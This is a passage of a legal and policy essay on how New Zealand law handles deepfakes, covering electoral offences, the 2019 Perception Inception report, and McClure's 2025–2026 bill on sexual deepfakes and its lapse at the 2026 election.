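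New Zealand votes on a Saturday, so a forger in the country who posts the video on the Friday commits the offence. Intention would be the easiest element to contest. The effort put into the video and its realism show that the forger wanted people to believe it, but not necessarily that he wanted to change their votes. A satirist may work just as hard. The choice of victim and the timing would usually be better evidence of that intention. A conviction would come long after the count, so section 199A can protect an election only by deterring forgers.

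### Where the election offence fails

Most people who spread such a video would believe it. They commit no offence under section 199A because they do not know it is false, and someone who had doubts can claim to have had none. On polling day, however, section 197 makes it an offence to publish any statement likely to influence how people vote, true or false, with a maximum fine of $20,000. A person who shares the video in good faith that day may therefore be liable for campaigning, although they could have shared it freely the night before.

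A forger can also avoid section 199A by publishing early. *Peters v The Electoral Commission*, a 2016 High Court case, arose partly from a Conservative Party pamphlet that was still on the party's website the day before the 2014 election, although the advertising regulator had told the party to change it. The Electoral Commission considered that section 199A did not apply, because the party had first published the material before the period began. Parliament rewrote the section in 2017. It now covers people who republish a false statement during the period, but not someone who published it earlier and leaves it online without drawing attention to it. In the election scenario, if the forger posted the video on Wednesday and said nothing more, and strangers who believed it shared it on Thursday and Friday, it seems that nobody would have committed the offence.

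People who vote early have even less protection, because they may see the video and vote before the period begins. Section 197A restricts campaigning during advance voting, but only inside the polling place and within ten metres of its entrance, so it does not help a voter watching a video at home. The rules on election advertisements do not protect these voters either, because they exempt individuals who post their own political views online without payment.

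Overseas publishers are a further problem because New Zealanders can easily watch videos on foreign websites whose owners have no reason to obey New Zealand electoral law. Barraclough and Barnes compared this with the case of the man accused of murdering Grace Millane, in which the New Zealand authorities struggled to stop foreign publishers from revealing details about him that could have endangered his trial.

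### Recklessness and a longer window

Barraclough and Barnes considered whether section 199A should also cover people who are reckless about whether a statement is false, as the Crimes Act's deception offence does. They thought this would be unjust in 2019, because a person can "scarcely be reckless towards a risk that few people are yet aware of". They expected the standard to become stricter as the public got used to deepfakes. They also worried that covering recklessness would discourage people from sharing genuine recordings that mattered to voters.

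The first objection seems overstated. Criminal recklessness in New Zealand generally means going ahead despite recognising a risk, so someone who had never heard of deepfakes would not be reckless. When Barraclough and Barnes wrote that a person "ought to be aware" that a video might be synthetic, they described something closer to negligence, which would expose far more people to prosecution. Deepfakes are also much better known now than in 2019. The worry about genuine recordings is harder to answer. A voter who receives a real leaked video on the Friday cannot quickly check it, and might reasonably decide not to risk a criminal charge by sharing it.

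The two-day period had critics from the beginning. In 2001 Richard Worth, a National Party MP, told Parliament that two days would be "nowhere near sufficient time" to correct a damaging falsehood, particularly in rural electorates. In the *Peters* case, Justice Mallon concluded that Parliament had kept the period short to avoid discouraging legitimate campaigning, and that a candidate facing a lie three days before the poll would have time to respond.

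Barraclough and Barnes were not convinced that deepfakes justified a longer period. They reasoned that deepfakes spread like any other digital file and, although perhaps more persuasive than a doctored photograph, were not clearly different enough to require a change. Proving that a video is fake might take weeks, and some fakes might never be disproved, so they suggested basing any new period on how long voters take to move on from a story, which gives Parliament no obvious number to write into the Act.

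Barraclough and Barnes's evidence also supports a period longer than two days more strongly than they allowed. The two-day rule assumes that a candidate with three days left can correct a lie. This may be true of a false claim in a pamphlet, but a denial is less convincing against a realistic video, and forensic proof may not arrive in time. But a longer period would also let the police investigate more ordinary political argument, and it would still not cover people who believed the video. Barraclough and Barnes thought existing law did "a relatively good job in narrow circumstances" and a relatively poor one elsewhere, but doubted that any new law could improve on it.

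### Electoral law and AI up to the 2026 election

Parliament amended the *Electoral Act 1993* again in December 2025, but the version in force on 1 January 2026 describes the offence in the same words that Barraclough and Barnes quoted. The offence therefore still requires actual knowledge that the statement is false. *A Deepfaked World*, an article by the student group Equal Justice Project, calls political deepfakes "relatively unregulated" and says sections 197 and 199A offer so little protection because they cover only a short period.

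AI advertising itself became news during the campaign for the November 2026 general election, in articles such as the Otago Daily Times' *AI enters election campaign arena* (2026) and *The impact of AI ads on the election campaign* (2026). Section 199A has little bearing on most campaign advertising, whether or not it was made with AI, because even a knowingly false advertisement is not an offence under the section if it runs only in the earlier weeks of the campaign.

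Voters were also turning to AI for advice. A polling expert quoted in 1News' *First election where many Kiwis use AI to help decide vote* (2026) said it was probably the first election in which "a significant chunk of Kiwis" did so. Chatbot advice is not a deepfake, but it makes the exception that Barraclough and Barnes thought so unlikely look more ordinary. When a chatbot misstates a party's policy to a voter, there may be no person who knows the statement is false.

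Some other places have legislated against political deepfakes directly. According to NSW Parliament's *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, the New South Wales government introduced reforms in March 2026 that included a ban on publishing deepfakes during an election period. South Australia, many American states and one Canadian province also have laws on political deepfakes. Members of the New South Wales parliament debated whether the new offences were compatible with the Australian Constitution's implied freedom of political communication. Much the same concern had made Barraclough and Barnes cautious about extending section 199A. The state's 2027 election will be an early test of the ban.

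## The argument against a deepfake statute and how it was received

Barraclough and Barnes did not want New Zealand to rush to pass a law like New South Wales's election ban, and they argued against a general deepfake statute.

1. A good deal of New Zealand law already deals with deception, privacy, reputation and harmful content, and most of it applies however somebody made the recording.
2. "Fake" and "manipulated" are too unstable to serve as the basis of an offence.
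3. Synthetic media is a form of expression, which the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 protects, so the state has to justify restricting it.
4. Victims struggle mainly for practical reasons, such as cost, delay and a shortage of experts, and a new statute would not remove these.
5. Agencies and courts should therefore apply existing law first, and Parliament should amend particular provisions where a gap appears.

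The word "deepfake" was already losing its meaning in 2019. The *New Zealand Listener* had put "Deep Fake" on a special issue that was mostly about online misinformation, and people had nicknamed an OpenAI text generator "deepfakes for text". Barraclough and Barnes feared that a ban on deepfakes would later cover things Parliament had never considered, or that the authorities would enforce it only against unpopular views. "Manipulated" would be no better as a legal term, because it describes every digital photograph, and whether something is "false" depends on context.

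The Bill of Rights Act allows only those limits on expression that can be "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". Barraclough and Barnes pointed out that lying is illegal only in particular settings, such as fraud. A general offence of making false videos would therefore treat a lie on film more harshly than the same lie in a letter. The technology also has good uses, such as Project Revoice, which was recreating the voices of people who had lost theirs to motor neurone disease.

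Barraclough and Barnes emphasised the practical barriers most. Few experts anywhere can establish whether a recording is fake. A court case may cost more than the victim could recover, and it takes far longer than a video takes to spread. The maker may be anonymous, overseas or one of several people who contributed. They attributed most of these problems to "service delivery and resource availability", and many of their recommendations follow from that. They wanted government agencies to agree on which of them was responsible for what, tell the public, and secure access to digital forensics. They also suggested that New Zealand, with its large visual-effects industry, might sell forensic services abroad.

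*Perception Inception* still leaves open whether New Zealand needs new law, saying "we do not rule this out", and expects any such law to come through "nuanced amendment to existing regulation". It proposes one such amendment, to the definition of an intimate visual recording in section 216G of the Crimes Act. IT Brief quoted a passage in which the pair called it "completely legitimate to call for regulatory intervention", provided that whoever did so explained exactly what they were proposing.

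### Whether the existing law is enough

Perception Inception identifies fifteen legal regimes that touch on synthetic media, which gives a victim's lawyer somewhere to start but is little evidence that the victim will get a remedy. Barraclough and Barnes mostly declined to judge whether each law was adequate. Without that judgment, it is hard to support their position that they were "not convinced" substantial new law was necessary. A statute can cover an act and still require proof that nobody can supply. For example, the main offence in the Harmful Digital Communications Act covers a man who posts a sexual deepfake only if he meant to cause serious distress.

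Their fourth premise is stronger, because it compares existing law with what might replace it. It holds for some obstacles, since no statute makes an anonymous forger in another country easier to find. But what a prosecutor has to prove depends on how Parliament writes the offence. If Parliament makes it a crime to share a sexual image of somebody without consent, whether the image is real or synthetic, the prosecutor doesn't need a forensic expert or evidence of motive.

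Parliament can also put duties on companies, which are usually easier to find than their customers. Barraclough and Barnes were wary of this and compared makers of synthetic media tools to knife manufacturers, who do not have to prevent every stabbing. They conceded that Photoshop and photocopiers already contain safeguards against copying banknotes. The knife comparison seems weaker for a "nudify" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude and has few innocent uses.

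Evidence from Europe gives the fourth premise some support. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men depicted in, or associated with, deepfake pornography. Members in countries with deepfake-specific laws were no less exposed. Shultz blames poor enforcement and argues that taking images down does little about the tools that produce them. More than a month after the seizure of one large deepfake site, Google searches still returned 47 records from it.

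However, some of these laws are very new (Italy's dates from October 2025), and a stranger anywhere in the world can make a fake of a politician. A law may do more in a school where everybody knows who made the image. *New Zealand is falling behind on tech regulations* (MacManus, 2026) reports that, according to Australia's eSafety Commission, several commonly used nudify apps have gone offline since sharing sexual deepfakes became a crime there in 2024. The timing doesn't prove that the law was responsible, but it is some reason to think new law would achieve something.

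### The American definition

Barraclough told the NZ Herald that Senator Sasse's 2018 bill, the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act, risked violating human rights. Yet the bill's "reasonable observer" is hard to distinguish from the reasonable person in the veridicality condition of *Perception Inception*. The bill's definition is also narrower, since it covers only false records of what an individual said or did.

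If the reasonable person test is dependable enough to organise all of New Zealand law on synthetic media, a legislature could presumably use it too. Barraclough and Barnes might answer that a framework only has to help lawyers think, whereas people need to know in advance whether they are about to commit a crime, and a satirist cannot be sure who will take a joke seriously. That is a fair objection to an offence based on the definition alone, but a legislature can also require an intention to deceive or cause harm, which protects a satirist who misleads people by accident.

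Barraclough's main example in the NZ Herald gives his argument little support. The comedian Tom Sainsbury used a Snapchat filter to impersonate politicians such as Paula Bennett, and the authors warned that over-reaching legislation could stamp out such obvious satire. A ban on all manipulated video would certainly cover Sainsbury's impersonations, but Sasse's definition would exclude them because no reasonable observer would take a Snapchat filter for the real Paula Bennett.

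Barraclough and Barnes also saw a warning in the criticism of other foreign proposals. Singapore's bill on online falsehoods, which would let the government order publishers to display the government's corrections, supports their fears about expression fairly well. The opposition to New York's bill on digital replicas is weaker evidence because it came from Disney, NBCUniversal and the Motion Picture Association of America, whose members might have had to get permission for the replicas they used.

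### The reaction in 2019

The Science Media Centre asked three academics for comment. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, called the report "a substantial contribution" and agreed with its warning against knee-jerk regulation. Donald Matheson thought it was a good report "apart from the title". He agreed with its caution about passing a new law for each new technology or giving censors and police greater powers, and he supported clarifying privacy guidelines on fake images made without consent. Minh Nguyen explained how the technology worked and called it potentially dangerous, but gave no opinion on the legal argument.

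Their reservations were about what the report had left out. Fletcher wanted more attention to the state of democracy, with trust in institutions falling and polarisation rising, and worried about synthetic media in the 2020 American presidential election. Matheson said the greatest problem was the financial plight of journalism, which lawyers could do little about. He thought journalists were the people best trained to check doubtful material quickly, and he favoured regulating the structure of the media to make it harder for misinformation to take hold. He also wanted ways to expose, and sometimes prosecute, people who use fakes to cause panic. None of the three was a lawyer, so the round-up did not test the statutory analysis that makes up most of the report.

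Press coverage relied heavily on Barraclough. RNZ's *Deepfakes, synthetic media a threat to democracy* (2019) introduced a radio interview with him on the day of publication. The headline was more alarming than the report, which said society was nowhere near a "collapse of reality". In the press release on Scoop, Barraclough said "harms can come from both too much scepticism as well as not enough". The release came out a few days after the Christchurch Call, an international pledge to curb terrorist content online that followed the mosque shootings in March. Some people were calling for a social media regulator, and Barraclough asked what standards it would apply and whether existing agencies would do better.

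In a short version of the legal argument, he told the NZ Herald that the Crimes Act deals with deception for gain, the Harmful Digital Communications Act deals with malice, and the Privacy Act applies because "the wrong personal information is still personal information". This summary leaves out the man who posts a sexual deepfake of a woman for other men to enjoy, without seeking money or trying to distress her.

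By then, Barraclough and Barnes had also given evidence about synthetic media and political deception to a select committee, a small group of MPs that examines bills and other questions. They appeared by video link and told the MPs that the conferencing software had a built-in tool for touching up the speaker's face.

### Sexual deepfakes since 2019

In 2022, Parliament added section 22A to the Harmful Digital Communications Act, which made it an offence to post an intimate visual recording without the consent of the person in it, even without intent to cause harm. An individual can face up to two years in prison or a fine of $50,000. But the amendment did not expressly extend the definition of an intimate visual recording to synthetic images. The explanatory note to Laura McClure's later *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* says that widening the definition will mean that section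 22A "will apply to created images", which implies that it does not clearly do so now.

The 2022 change therefore helped people whose former partners had posted real images, but for a deepfake, prosecutors still had to rely on the older offence, which required intent. McClure told a select committee in July 2026 that this requirement made it hard for police to prosecute, and that they had not pursued some cases she knew of any further, according to Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026). She acknowledged one successful prosecution earlier in the year. McClure was arguing for her own bill, so her account of police practice deserves some caution, but anyone reading the offence would expect the weakness she described.

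Demand for help seems to have grown since then. In Scoop's *Parliament Will Vote On ACT MP's Bill To Ban Deepfake Abuse*, McClure said that Netsafe was receiving daily complaints from people depicted in sexual deepfakes, and that school principals had told her the problem was growing.

Existing law had dealt poorly with sexual deepfakes in the seven years to 2026. This counts against Barraclough and Barnes's general advice to give it a chance, but less against their specific advice, because in 2019 they had identified the uncertainty in section 216G and asked Parliament to resolve it. If Parliament had done so in 2022, when it was already legislating on intimate images, section 22A might have covered deepfakes from the start.

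### McClure's bill

McClure is an MP for ACT, one of the three parties in the coalition government that held office before the 2026 election. In 2025 she showed Parliament a fake nude photograph she had made of herself. MPs who are not ministers depend on a ballot to get most of their bills debated, and RNZ's *Bill to criminalise explicit 'deepfakes' pulled from ballot* (2025) reported that her bill was drawn in October 2025. Dexter's *Deepfake bill gets unanimous support* reported that it passed its first reading unanimously in May 2026.

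The bill would widen the definition of an intimate visual recording in both the Crimes Act and the Harmful Digital Communications Act. It would add any visual recording that somebody has "created, synthesised, or altered" without the subject's knowledge or consent and that "appears to show" the subject naked, in underwear, having sex, showering or using the toilet. The subject is anyone who "is, or appears to be," depicted. The new definition would cover face-swaps and bodies generated entirely by software. Because the Crimes Act offences include making and possessing such recordings, someone who made a sexual deepfake and showed it to nobody could go to prison for up to three years.

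The bill closely matches in form the amendment that Barraclough and Barnes foresaw. They had asked Parliament to say whether section 216G was mainly about capturing images or manipulating them, and under the bill it covers both. McClure, in Scoop, called the bill "a simple tweak to existing laws" and said it would neither ban a technology nor create a new regulatory regime. Apart from the title, the bill's clauses use neither "deepfake" nor "fake". The explanatory note does not mention *Perception Inception*, so the report may not have influenced the bill.

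In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) found that legislators tend to fit offences on sexual deepfakes into their existing criminal law. In England and Wales, it is now an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of another person without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. South Korea punishes creating sexual deepfakes with up to seven years in prison, and possessing or even watching them with up to three. These countries have followed the method that Barraclough and Barnes recommended, but they evidently concluded that their existing law was not enough.

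The bill had wide support among those who made submissions. The Helen Clark Foundation (2026) said that, with one small change, the bill would treat deepfakes like "real" intimate images. The Privacy Commissioner supported it, as did the Children's Commissioner in Mana Mokopuna's *Submission to the Social Services and Community Select Committee* (2026), which also asked for a rise in the age of consent to such images from 16 to 18, an online safety regulator and a ban on nudify apps. A separate parliamentary inquiry had recommended the regulator and the app ban in March, according to the National Party's *Final report into youth harm online released by select committee* (2026). McClure herself called the bill a "first step" and urged MPs to consider a wider revamp of the law and possible regulation of AI. These proposals go well beyond anything in *Perception Inception*.

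The New Zealand Law Society supported the bill's aim but made the most detailed criticism of it. Its submission, *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), asked who decides whether a person "appears to be" in a recording. Suppose a woman agrees to be filmed in an intimate video, and a second woman of similar build thinks it looks like her. Close friends would not confuse the two, but colleagues might. The bill does not specify whose impression counts, or whether the prosecution has to prove it.

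The New Zealand Law Society also thought the bill might cover political satire. It gave the example of an altered video showing a politician in long woolly underpants after he had argued for cutting pensioners' help with winter heating. The video would fit the words "clad solely in undergarments" but would not be sexual. The society suggested a defence for anyone who could show that an image was solely satire or political comment. It accepted that this would reverse the usual burden of proof, but thought the courts would probably allow it. Barraclough and Barnes had warned about broad drafting of this section, and the society's example suggests they were right.

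Another problem with the wording is that it could cover ordinary photographs made without AI. The existing definition mostly applies to people in places where they can expect privacy, but the new clause has no such limit, and "created" is broad. A newspaper photographer who takes a picture of a streaker at a rugby match has arguably created a recording, without the streaker's consent, that appears to show him naked. A court would probably read the clause more narrowly in view of the bill's purpose, but Parliament could write the narrower meaning into the clause. The clause also does not require the image to look real. Sasse's reasonable observer test, or the similar test in *Perception Inception*, would add that requirement and give the Law Society a better idea of whose impression counts.

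The New Zealand Parliament's page for McClure's bill gave the committee until 19 November to report. But Parliament dissolved on 1 October, as Xinhua's *New Zealand parliament dissolved ahead of November election* (2026) reported, and the country voted on 7 November. News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026) cited a count of more than 60 bills that would lapse, 25 of them still with select committees. The bill was still in committee in the last days of September, according to MacManus, so it lapsed too, and will stay lapsed unless the new Parliament votes to reinstate it.

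The final results left the governing coalition short of a majority and dependent on the small Opportunity Party, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). Neville's *Wtf is going on and other burning post-election questions, answered* (2026) explained that the parties were still negotiating on 4 December, with no deadline for forming a government. Every party in the last Parliament voted for McClure's bill at its first reading, so reviving it should not be controversial.
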